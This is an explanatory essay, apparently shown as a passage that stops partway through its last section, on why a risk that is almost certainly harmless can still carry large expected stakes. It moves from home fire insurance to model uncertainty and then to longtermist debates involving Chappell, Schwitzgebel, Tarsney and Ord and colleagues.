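# Why "almost certainly harmless" does not make a risk small in expectation

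## Probability, stakes and expected value

A risk that will almost certainly come to nothing can still be worth paying to protect against, as with house insurance. Someone in the United States reports a home structure fire every 96 seconds, according to the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries*, which comes to about 329,000 a year. The country had 146.7 million housing units in 2024, according to census data in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Housing Inventory Estimate*. Roughly one home in 445 has a reported fire in a year, and many of those fires leave the house standing. An owner who predicts a year without a fire is right more than 99.7% of the time. Yet PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle free home insurance claim* (2024) reports that about 88% of American homeowners hold a policy, some of them because a mortgage lender insists on it.

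The owners who insure against fire can agree that one probably won't happen, because whether to insure also depends on what a fire would cost and on the price of the cover. Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty, combine chances and stakes in a single number called the expected value. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Philosophers and risk analysts have applied the same reasoning to much larger and rarer disasters, up to human extinction. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued in 2025 that an estimate of expected stakes has to concentrate on the unlikely, high-stakes possibilities. His critics doubt that the probabilities people assign to such possibilities are justified, or that very small probabilities should decide anything.

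### What goes into the calculation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides a decision into acts, states and outcomes. When a property owner considers fire insurance, the act is the choice to insure or not, the state is whether a fire occurs, which the owner cannot control, and the outcome is what the two produce together. The stakes of a possibility are how much better or worse things would be if it were real. Expected stakes are the average of these amounts, each weighted by its probability.

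Insurers can estimate the probability of a fire from past records. Nobody has such a record for an event that has never happened, so its probability has to be a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim based on how strongly they believe it. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a speaker who strongly believes that she is alive, is less confident that her next conference talk will go well, and strongly disbelieves that the talk will concern the Mongol Empire. Many expected-value theorists read all probabilities as credences, while others prefer objective chances or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The choice matters because a person can sincerely hold a credence that the evidence does not support.

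Where there are only two outcomes the sum is short. Write L for the loss in the likely case, H for the loss in the unlikely and worse case, and p for the probability of the worse case. Then

expected loss = (1 − p)L + pH.

In *Risk and uncertainty exercises*, Collins gives the example of a $1,000,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down. Without a fire the owner loses nothing, so L is 0 and the expected loss is 0.999 × $0 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. For a $2,000 garden shed with the same chance of fire, the expected loss is $2. A reassurance, meaning a claim that an outcome is very probably harmless, such as "there is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens", is equally true of the house and the shed because it specifies only the probability p, not the size of the harm H.

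Insurers track the two factors separately. The Insurance Information Institute, an American industry body, distinguishes the frequency of claims (how many per 100 policies) from their severity (the average payment per claim). For fire and lightning in 2014–2018, Stacker's *Most expensive types homeowner loss claims* gives a frequency of 0.28 claims per 100 homes a year and a severity of $79,785. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about $223 per home per year.

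In Collins's exercise the premium is $100 more than the expected loss, so an owner who counted only dollars would decline the policy. Most people would still buy it, and the usual explanation is that a dollar is worth more to them in some outcomes than in others. Occidental College's *Law's Order, Friedman*, course notes on a book by the economist David Friedman, gives the owner's reason in his words: after a fire "dollars will be worth much more to me". The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made the general point in 1738 with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for it may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper.

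The formula still works when value replaces money. Suppose losing the house would ruin the owner, who therefore regards it as 3,000 times as bad as losing $1,000, although the dollar loss is only 1,000 times as large. If losing $1,000 counts as one unit of badness, paying the premium counts as about 1.1 units and going uninsured has an expected badness of 0.001 × 3,000 = 3 units, so the policy is a good buy. Economists call value measured this way "utility" and its probability-weighted average "expected utility".

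Changing how much the outcomes matter can change a decision, even if everything else stays the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a walker has to decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6.

| Valuation | Act | Value if it rains (0.6) | Value if it stays dry (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First | Leave it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
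| Second | Take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | Leave it | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Both valuations rank staying dry without carrying an umbrella best, carrying one second, and getting wet worst, and the chance of rain is the same in both cases. But the walker should take the umbrella under the first valuation and leave it under the second, because the second treats getting wet as less bad relative to carrying the umbrella. Knowing which outcome is likelier and which is worse is therefore not enough to decide whether to take it.

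### The most likely outcome, the median and the mean

"What to expect" can mean the most likely outcome, the median, or the mean, which is also called the expected value. Half of the probability lies at or below the median and half at or above it. For something like adult height, the three are nearly equal, which may be why people switch between them without noticing.

For household losses, the most likely outcome differs from the expected value. About 5% of insured American homes make a claim in a year, and the average property damage payout in 2018–2022 was $15,747, according to Insurance Information Institute figures reported by PropertyCasualty360. The most likely payout to a given household in a given year is therefore $0. The median is also $0, and would stay there until half of all households claimed. The mean is 0.05 × $15,747, or about $787. Insurers have to base premiums on the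 mean, because a premium based on the typical household's loss would be $0 and leave them unable to cover claims.

Much of that mean comes from a few homes. Fire and lightning produced roughly one claim in eighteen, if the earlier period's rate of 0.28 per 100 still held, but they account for $223 of the $787, more than a quarter. These costly fires lie in the tail of the distribution, the unlikely outcomes at its extreme end, which here are also the outcomes with the highest stakes. An insurer that ignored every fire could still describe the ordinary household's year almost correctly, but it would set the premium far too low.

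A mean is still a poor forecast. The average roll of a die is 3.5, but no single roll can be 3.5. *[Stats4EA] Expectations are not Outcomes* gives this example and warns against treating the expected value as a scenario and planning around it. For the same reason, no household should prepare for a $787 fire. The post also mentions the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean because its tail is too fat (its probabilities fall too slowly toward the extremes).

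### Choices made once

Insurers can rely on averages because they cover many houses, but the owner has only one, which either burns or does not. Why should an average over outcomes that mostly never happen guide a person who chooses once?

One alternative is to choose whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, found two faults in this rule. It favours a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would take. It can also rank options in a circle. Let X be a gamble slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, let Y be no gamble, and let Z be a gamble slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z. But it also ranks Z above X, because Z turns out better unless X brings its small gain and Z its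 small loss, which happens only a little more than a quarter of the time. In the homeowner's case, the rule would have her refuse insurance at any price, because going uninsured leaves her better off 999 times in 1,000, whether the premium is $1,100 or $1.

The traditional argument for maximising expected value relies on repetition, so it gives only weak support for doing so in one-off choices. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent, identical gambles is very likely to be close to the expected value of one, so a person who always maximises expected value will probably do well over time. But people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and the options differ each time. The law also requires the gambles to be independent, and even then an average close to the expected value is very likely rather than certain.

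Samuelson was writing about a mistake people make about repeated bets. He offered some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One declined, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets because he was then almost sure to come out ahead. His chance of doing so was indeed over 99%. Samuelson replied that the probability of a gain was not enough to justify the series, since the worst case had grown to a loss of $10,000. He then proved that if his colleague maximised expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series might bring him to, he must refuse the series too. After 99 tosses, the last one is a single bet, which he would decline if he could. So 100 tosses are worse than 99, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. Repeating a bet that an expected-utility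 maximiser would refuse at each step therefore cannot make it worth taking.

Decision theorists who want to justify maximizing expected utility without appealing to repeated choices usually turn to representation theorems. The best known, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, concerns a person's preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, utilities can be assigned to the prizes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One axiom is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The rule of choosing whichever option will probably leave you better off violates it. A person who departs from expected utility must break at least one axiom, even if she chooses only once in her life.

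How much this proves depends on whether the axioms are requirements of reason. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a machine that gives electric shocks. It has a thousand settings, each stronger than the last by too little for him to feel, and he receives $10,000 for every step up. Each step looks worth taking, but the last setting is agony. Some philosophers conclude that intransitive preferences can be reasonable. A person can also behave as if they had certain utilities without having them. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing account. It lists four sources of trouble: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

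In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes a one-off choice between two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The most likely and median outcomes of giving to B are both zero lives saved, but the expected number is ten, so a maximiser of expected value gives to B. Many people accept this at 1% but balk when the probability is minuscule and the payoff astronomical, and some theorists reject expected value for such cases.

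### Doubt about the model

So far the probabilities have been given. In practice they come from a model, a set of assumptions about how the world works that is used to calculate probabilities and values. A model can include plenty of uncertainty and still be wrong.

In a footnote, Samuelson assumes that his coin is fairly new, since an old one might have developed a bias. Someone who treats the coin as fair is uncertain only about how it will land, and their model gives each side a probability of one half. Doubt about whether the coin is fair is separate. It is an example of model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right.

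On a single toss, uncertainty about a coin's bias can give the same probabilities as chance alone. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 70% of the time or one that lands heads 30% of the time. Her probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. Over a hundred tosses, a fair coin will nearly always give between 40 and 60 heads, whereas hers will give about 70 or about 30 and hardly ever a number near 50. The luck of individual tosses evens out with repetition, but a mistake about the coin's bias affects every toss.

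The million-dollar house can have the same problem. The figure of 1 in 1,000 might hold only if the wiring is sound. Suppose the owner is 95% confident that it is, and that faulty wiring would raise the yearly chance of losing the house to 1 in 50. The expected loss is $1,000 if the wiring is sound and $20,000 if it is faulty. Weighting the two models by her confidence in each gives 0.95 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,950, and more than half of that comes from the model she thinks is probably false. The $1,100 premium, which was $100 more than the expected loss when only the sound-wiring model was counted, is $850 less when both are.

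## The argument for looking at the unlikely, high-stakes cases

More than half of the expected loss from the doubtful wiring came from a model that the owner was 95% sure was false. Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that estimates of what is at stake in humanity's long-term future have the same structure on a far larger scale. He was responding to a collection of essays on longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. Some of the contributors doubt that such effects should count for much. Chappell replies that even if a model on which these effects are small deserves 99% of our confidence, the expected stakes can still be high. He draws on a paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg about the chance that a reassuring calculation is itself flawed.

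### One credible model is enough

Chappell does not number his premises, but the argument needs four.

1. Expected stakes are the average of the stakes on each model, weighted by the credence that the model warrants.
2. At least one model with extremely high stakes warrants a credence of about 1%.
3. One per cent of those stakes is still a large amount.
4. Nothing in the other 99% has the opposite sign and enough weight to offset it.

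It follows that the expected stakes are high, however many low-stakes models share the remaining credence.

The homeowner got her figure of $1,950 by averaging across models, and anyone who accepts expected value and has doubts about the model has reason to do the same. The 1% is only an illustration. In December 2025, Chappell defended the essay in comments on a critical post by the philosopher David Thorstad, Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). Chappell wrote that his numbers would suffice for readers whose priors (the credences they start from) were close to his own. At a credence of 1%, stakes are "extremely high" when they exceed 99 times the average of the rest, because the high-stakes model then contributes more than everything else combined.

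The essay puts the condition about opposite signs in a parenthesis, and a commenter called TFD pressed Chappell on it. TFD pointed out that many moderate terms of the opposite sign could cancel a large one just as well as a single equal and opposite term could. Chappell answered by distinguishing pro tanto stakes, what one possibility contributes by itself, from net stakes, what remains after adding in everything else. A 1% chance of extremely high stakes guarantees high pro tanto stakes but not high net stakes.

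It is therefore harder to argue that expected stakes are low than that they are high. One credible model on which the stakes are high is enough to make them high in expectation, provided nothing offsets it. Anyone who thinks they are low has to address every high-stakes model and show that even the one most favourable to high stakes is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so".

In a footnote, Chappell grants that anyone may assign a vanishingly low credence to a claim if they sincerely believe it warranted. He does so himself with Pascal's mugger, a stranger in a thought experiment who promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. He finds the long-term scenarios far more credible than the mugger's promise, but accepts that others may dispute this. The argument depends on a credence that it doesn't supply, so two people can agree on all the reasoning and still disagree about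 the stakes if one gives the crucial model a probability of 1% and the other 10⁻²⁰.

### Counting factors of ten

Suppose that a benign model, with a credence of 99%, implies a loss of 1, and that a high-stakes model, with a credence of 1%, implies a loss of 1,000,000. The units could be lives or dollars. Then

expected loss = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 0.99 + 10,000 = 10,000.99.

The total is the sum of a benign term, 0.99, and a tail term, 10,000. If the benign model turned out to imply no loss, the total would fall by 0.99, to 10,000. If the tail probability turned out to be 0.5% rather than 1%, the total would fall to about 5,001. The tail term is smaller than the benign term only when the tail probability is below about one in a million.

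| Chance of the benign outcome | Benign term | Tail term | Expected loss (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 500,000 | 500,001 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 100,000 | 100,001 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 99.99% | 0.9999 | 100 | 101 |
| 99.999% | about 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 99.9999% | about 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 99.99999% | about 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A listener who hears only that something is 99% safe learns little about the expected loss, which here is still 10,000 times the loss in the benign case. Stronger evidence of safety still matters, and how much it reduces the expected loss depends on how many factors of ten it takes off the tail's probability. Going from 99% to 99.99% safe divides the expected loss by about 100, while going from 50% to 99% divides it by only 50, even though the first change adds less than one percentage point and the second adds 49. In ordinary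 talk, people might use 99% and 99.99% interchangeably because both sound close to certainty.

Lowering the tail probability eventually brings little further gain. Once the benign case is more than 99.9999% likely, most of the remaining loss comes from the benign term, so another tenfold cut in the tail probability reduces the total by less than half. This point comes later when the high-stakes loss is larger. If that loss were a trillion, the two terms would not be equal until the tail probability had fallen to one in a trillion.

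### Where an estimator's effort should go

The same example shows which errors matter. The table changes one quantity at a time. As before, L is the benign loss, H is the high-stakes loss and p is the tail probability.

| Change | New expected loss | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| L falls from 1 to 0 | 10,000 | down 0.01% |
| L rises from 1 to 10 | 10,009.9 | up 0.09% |
| H falls by half | 5,000.99 | down 50% |
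| p falls by half | 5,000.995 | down 50% |
| H rises tenfold | 100,000.99 | up 900% |
| p rises tenfold | 100,000.9 | up 900% |

Doubling p or H nearly doubles the expected loss, while doubling L barely changes it. Derivatives can mislead here because they ignore how uncertain each estimate is. Adding one unit to L raises the expected loss by 0.99 and adding one unit to H raises it by only 0.01, but an estimate of L is unlikely to be off by more than a few units, while an estimate of H could be off by hundreds of thousands. It is more useful to vary each quantity across the whole range that the evidence leaves open and see how much the expected loss changes.

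This is why the number of credible models that imply low stakes hardly matters. Suppose ten rival models share 99% of the probability and predict losses between 0 and 10, while the remaining 1% carries a loss of a million. Settling which of the ten is right would change the expected loss of about 10,000 by at most 9.9, or about a tenth of 1%. An estimator's time is better spent on the remaining case, checking whether its probability is 1% or 0.001% and whether the loss would really be a million.

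There are two reasons to stop short of that. First, the decision may already be clear. If a measure costing 50 would remove the whole loss, it is worth buying as long as p is above about 1 in 20,000. Someone with good evidence that p is between 0.1% and 10% can buy it without refining the estimate, even though the expected loss varies a hundredfold across that range. Second, there may be no obtainable evidence about p. Further work would then only produce a more elaborate guess, and the estimator does better to report a wide range.

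### The best model fallacy

In the Reflective Altruism comments, Chappell also warned against what he called the best model fallacy, which is to choose the most likely model and calculate expected value from that model alone. The homeowner would commit it if she reasoned that her wiring is probably sound, took $1,000 as her expected loss and turned down the $1,100 policy. The mistake is easy to miss because she has considered an unlikely outcome, and her $1,000 comes entirely from a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire. But that is the chance of fire if the wiring is sound, and she has left out the possibility that it isn't.

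Relying on the most likely model does little harm when the other models imply similar stakes. It goes badly wrong when another model's stakes are high enough to more than offset its lower probability, as when that model is 99 times less likely but the harm it implies is a million times greater.

Chappell suspects that something like this lies behind a disagreement that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney report in the collection. Some longtermists think the best long-term projects are worth at most ten times as much as a near-term benchmark, and others think they are worth 10,000 times as much or more. Suppose each camp gives its own figure a 99% chance of being right and the other camp's figure 1%, with the benchmark held fixed. The high camp's average is then about 9,900, close to its original 10,000. The low camp's average is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 109.9, about eleven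 times its original estimate. To keep its average below 11, the low camp would have to give the other figure no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, which takes much more confidence than just thinking that figure is wrong.

Chappell applies this principle to a paper by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden on standard models of population. In those models, a disaster that destroys capital along with people can leave the population permanently smaller than an equally deadly pandemic would, because a pandemic leaves the survivors with all the capital. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their calculations at face value. Chappell thinks the possibility deserves attention even if their assumptions are very likely mistaken, so long as nobody can rule them out. Many other speculative projects could qualify for attention on the same grounds. Choosing among them requires actual credences,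 which a rule against premature dismissal does not provide.

### Schwitzgebel's compounding odds

Chappell named Eric Schwitzgebel as a senior philosopher who had committed the fallacy. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that expected effects a billion or more years from now should not influence our decisions. In one part of his case, the negligibility argument, he grants that we might be able to tell which actions are more likely to do good than harm that far in the future. But he argues that the odds of doing good would still be negligible, because the probabilities compound over time.

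In his example, a $100,000 donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra happy lives, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of leading to ten trillion, and so on. Each of these possibilities adds one life to the expected total, so with a ceiling of 10⁵⁰ lives the donation is worth 39 lives. If instead the chance of a trillion lives is one in ten quadrillion, and each tenfold increase in lives makes the outcome twenty times less likely, the donation is worth 1/5,000 of a life, even without a ceiling.

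Schwitzgebel uses voting to judge which numbers are more reasonable. In an election with ten million voters, one vote has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive. He thinks a one-in-a-trillion chance, which is only 100,000 times smaller, is far too high for an action whose influence has to last a billion years.

For the donation to make the difference, an unbroken chain of events must connect it to the extra lives. The chain breaks if a later event undoes the benefit or if the benefit would have happened anyway. With a 50% chance of a break in each century, the chance that the chain lasts a billion years is below 1 in 10^1,000,000. Schwitzgebel then tries more generous assumptions. He allows a 1% chance that, if we survive the next 10,000 years, we will nearly eliminate existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) and lock in good values. After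 that, he puts the chance of a break at 1% per million years. A billion years contains 1,000 such periods, so the chain would have about a 0.004% chance of lasting (0.99^1,000). Multiplying by the initial 1% gives about 4 in 10 million, before counting the small chance that the donation does any good in the first 10,000 years.

Chappell objects, in the Reflective Altruism thread, that the argument explicitly relies on a single model with a constant probability. The objection applies most clearly to an earlier version of the argument. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply on Chappell's blog, quotes Schwitzgebel as supposing that many future generations will face an existential risk of perhaps 1 in 100 per century or more, and as concluding that humanity cannot survive a million years of it. At exactly 1 in 100, the chance of surviving that long is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. But suppose someone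 assigns 99% probability to this model and 1% to a future in which risk falls far enough to leave an even chance of lasting a million years. Her overall probability of survival is then 0.5%, almost all of which comes from the second possibility.

The 50% chance of a break per century in the 2025 paper is equally fragile, since almost any credence in the more generous scenario outweighs it. Including that scenario partly answers the charge, however, because Schwitzgebel gives a much safer future a 1% chance and carries it through the multiplication, as Chappell recommends. But he does not allow for doubt about the rate of breaks in that future. Suppose we are 99% confident in his rate of 1% per million years and give the remaining 1% to a rate of 1% per billion years. The chance that the chain lasts a billion years then rises about 230-fold, from 0.004% to about 1%. Nearly all of the increase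 comes from a model that we think is probably false.

So the charge applies to the calculations but only partly to the conclusion. Schwitzgebel says he is not committed to any particular odds. He argues that the chance of a vast benefit shrinks much faster than the imagined benefit grows, which does not require a constant rate. A 230-fold improvement would not overturn this claim if the donation's chance of making a difference started many factors of ten too low. He also accepts that we should take extinction seriously for its effects over the next thousand years or so, and objects only to justifying caution by appeal to the extremely distant future.

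### Tarsney's average over an unknown rate

Christian Tarsney had addressed the same worry without assuming a particular rate. In a working draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2019), he asked whether the importance of humanity's future grows faster than our capacity for predictable influence shrinks. The published version (Tarsney, 2023) compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which can save a life for about $3,000. The money would save about 333 people, or 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by health) at 30 QALYs each. The other is to fund pandemic-prevention research in the hope of averting an existential catastrophe.

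The research is very unlikely to make a difference. Tarsney estimates that spending $1 million on it raises the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that 5 billion people work 2,000 hours a year, which makes 10¹⁶ hours over a thousand years, and that $1 million buys 20,000 of those hours, or two trillionths of humanity's labour. His estimate therefore implies that all of humanity's labour together would shift the probability by one percentage point. He chose this estimate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to be unfavourable to longtermism. Other published estimates that he converts to the same form run as high as 10⁻⁷, five million times larger.

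If the research succeeds, its benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which its success makes no difference. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, in the world where the research failed, a new civilisation might evolve or arrive from elsewhere. Tarsney assumes that the annual probability of such an event, r, is constant beyond the next thousand years, so the average wait is then 1/r years.

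He calculates the result on two models. In the steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, so the value of the research is its chance of success times the value of a year of civilisation times 1/r. According to Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, the research beats the health programmes only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year, which means an average wait of 83 million years. If the world produces 6 billion QALYs a year, the research at that threshold is worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion × 83 million, or about 10,000 QALYs, the same as the health programmes.

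In the cubic growth model, people settle other star systems, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, and the value of civilisation grows with the volume they occupy, as the cube of time. The threshold for r is now about 0.000135 a year, more than 10,000 times higher, which Tarsney considers towards the upper end of the plausible range. The model is also far more sensitive to r. When most of the value comes from Earth, cutting r tenfold makes the research ten times as valuable. When most comes from settlement, the same cut makes it up to 10,000 times as valuable, because value that grows as t³ and survives with probability e^(−rt) has an expected total proportional to 1/r⁴. The multiplier is smaller when settlement reaches the edge of the galaxy, where stars become sparse, and when r is so small that the end of the habitable universe sets the limit. By contrast, Tarsney notes that changing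 the value of the health programmes by a factor of ten or a hundred would make little difference to his main conclusions.

A risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 0.0001 a year, which is below the cubic growth model's threshold of 0.000135. On that model, the research would beat the health programmes even if the risk never fell. Nearly all of the benefit would arrive within the first 100,000 years, so this result is compatible with Schwitzgebel's earlier claim about effects a billion years away. But it counts against concluding that the long-term stakes are low because humanity will not last a million years.

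Tarsney then drops the assumption that r is known. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk is 1 in 100 per century and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The average waits are 100 and 10,000 centuries, so the expected wait is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 199 centuries, and about half of that comes from the 1% chance of the lower rate. The chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is about 0.9%, and anyone who did last that long should be more than 99% confident in the lower rate. This is why, as Tarsney observes in a footnote, doubt about a constant rate works like a rate that declines over time towards the lowest one still possible.

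If we average the two rates before running the model, we get 0.99% per century. At that rate, the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is about 0.005%, which is roughly 190 times too low. So someone who replaces an uncertain quantity with its average can repeat the best model fallacy while believing they have allowed for uncertainty.

A commenter on Chappell's essay, tobycrisford, raised an objection that relies on the same effect. Suppose someone gives 10% to the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. A sceptic who gives it 10⁻²⁰ sounds absurdly overconfident. But the believer has to hold that extinction in some given later century is almost impossible, which sounds overconfident too. Both sides therefore hold a tiny credence, so pointing to one of them doesn't settle the dispute. Two days later tobycrisford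 withdrew the objection. The risk in century N only has to fall as 1/N for the expected value of the future to be enormous, and a risk of one in a million in the millionth century does not sound overconfident.

Uncertainty about a constant rate can produce exactly that decline. Someone who starts out treating every rate between 0 and 1 per century as equally likely should, after N centuries of survival, put the risk in the next century at 1/(N + 2), by a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace. Her expected wait until the catastrophe is infinite. But this result depends on how much credence she initially gave to rates very close to zero, so the dispute about credences remains, though it now concerns a different quantity.

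Tarsney's own estimate averages over both r and the choice of model. In Thornley's example, someone assigns a probability of at least one in a thousand to the cubic growth model. Given that model, she assigns at least one in a thousand to r being at most one in a million, and at least one in a million to a future in which people harness most of the energy of stars and the average star supports 10²⁵ lives at a time. The pandemic research then has more than 100 billion times the expected value of the health programmes. If the three conditions are independent, the minimum probability that all of them hold is one in a trillion, and the research itself has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference.

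One in a trillion is much harder to accept than Chappell's 1%. Tarsney reports that an anonymous reviewer would have given a probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the most extravagant scenario, which involves using the energy of whole stars and settling space at 80% of the speed of light. At that probability, the scenario adds effectively nothing to the expected value. Tarsney calls the figure overconfident but admits that the evidence does not indisputably support his own judgement. He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who maximise expected value whatever the probabilities, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs.

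### Is the point trivial?

Thorstad thought the best model fallacy was too obvious to need pointing out. "We are not enthusiastic about trivialities," he wrote in the Reflective Altruism thread. In his view, anyone worth talking to understands how uncertainty works, and the disagreements worth having are about probabilities, utilities and decision theories. He said his academic readers already know how expected value works. Many accept it as a guide to action but some do not, and a paper that invoked it would most likely draw objections to the framework.

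Chappell replied that the point was far from trivial, because a failure to account for model uncertainty is easy to overlook. Three days earlier, another commenter, David Mathers, had said that Thorstad obviously understood expected value. Chappell had responded that a person can understand a fact in the sense of having it stored in memory and still make a tempting inference that conflicts with it. He pointed to a paper in which Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false and concludes that this may tell against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell said that "probably false" is not enough for that conclusion, because a 1% credence in the hypothesis might support the opposite one. Mathers reread the paper and agreed that it did not clearly show the point, but he doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood anything and guessed that he had just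 not been careful enough.

The multiplication is trivial, and nobody in the exchange disputed it. It is also not new, since Tarsney was already averaging over rates and models in his 2019 draft. It is harder to notice when a published argument leaves out the averaging. Schwitzgebel's 2022 argument did, which changed the answer by more than forty orders of magnitude. Thorstad has a stronger complaint, about the probabilities rather than the arithmetic. He says longtermists assign probabilities like 1% to bold claims without the evidence to support them.

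## When the reassuring calculation may itself be wrong

If a 1% credence in a bold claim needs evidence, so does a one-in-a-billion credence that something will go wrong. Scientists sometimes supply that evidence by calculating the probability, but calculations can contain mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when a calculated probability is low enough, the chance of a mistake matters more than the figure. The paper, which Chappell drew on, uses the safety reports on particle colliders as its test case.

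### One in a billion becomes one in a million

Suppose the authors of a report calculate that some catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. They have assumed that their own argument is sound, so the figure holds only on that condition. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. By the axioms of probability,

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

P(X|A) is the probability of X given A, and ¬A means A is false. The report gives P(X|A), but a reader who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is needs P(X).

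In their example, Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. They also suppose that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and give it another one in a thousand. So

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001001.

That is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

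The homeowner with the doubtful wiring averaged over two models in the same way, but she knew what the alternative was and could estimate the fire risk it implied. Here the alternative is a mistake that nobody has identified. Authors can allow for errors in parts of their argument, but the argument that includes those allowances might also be wrong. The total would still be about one in a million even if the authors had calculated one in a trillion or declared the catastrophe impossible.

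### How often arguments fail

One way to estimate how often papers are seriously flawed is to count the ones that journals withdraw. In MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been withdrawn. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never withdrawn.

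Hospital dosing errors give a rough measure of how often people slip in simple arithmetic when a life may depend on the answer. Across several studies, a median of about 5% of drug administrations involved an error, and 15–40% of those errors concerned the dose, so about 1–2% of administrations involved a dosing error. Risk analysts probably do better, though not by many orders of magnitude, so the paper suggests a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription.

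None of these rates measures P(¬A) directly. The legal scholar Eric Johnson applies them to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN runs near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) suggests a chance of something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the collider's safety assessment is wrong. But the 11% is a share of statistical results rather than papers, and a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), an earlier article, accepts that CERN might fairly object to the comparison with MEDLINE, since its safety argument had received more scrutiny than most papers.

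The two unknowns in the formula, P(¬A) and P(X|¬A), also both depend on what counts as a flaw. If every slip counts, flaws are common but few of them make a catastrophe more likely, so P(X|¬A) must be low. If only errors that destroy the argument count, P(¬A) falls and P(X|¬A) rises. Combining the high P(¬A) from the first definition with the high P(X|¬A) from the second overstates the danger.

To estimate P(A) more carefully, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory could be Newtonian mechanics. The model, which they define more narrowly than a whole set of assumptions about the world, describes this asteroid and the Earth, and leaves out whatever the modeller thinks negligible. The calculations turn the model into a probability. Then

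P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose, and C means that the calculations are correct. C is independent of the other two because a person can do the sums correctly on a bad model.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was a failure of theory. He worked from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat, and arrived at 20 to 40 million years. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, so checking his work would not have exposed the error.

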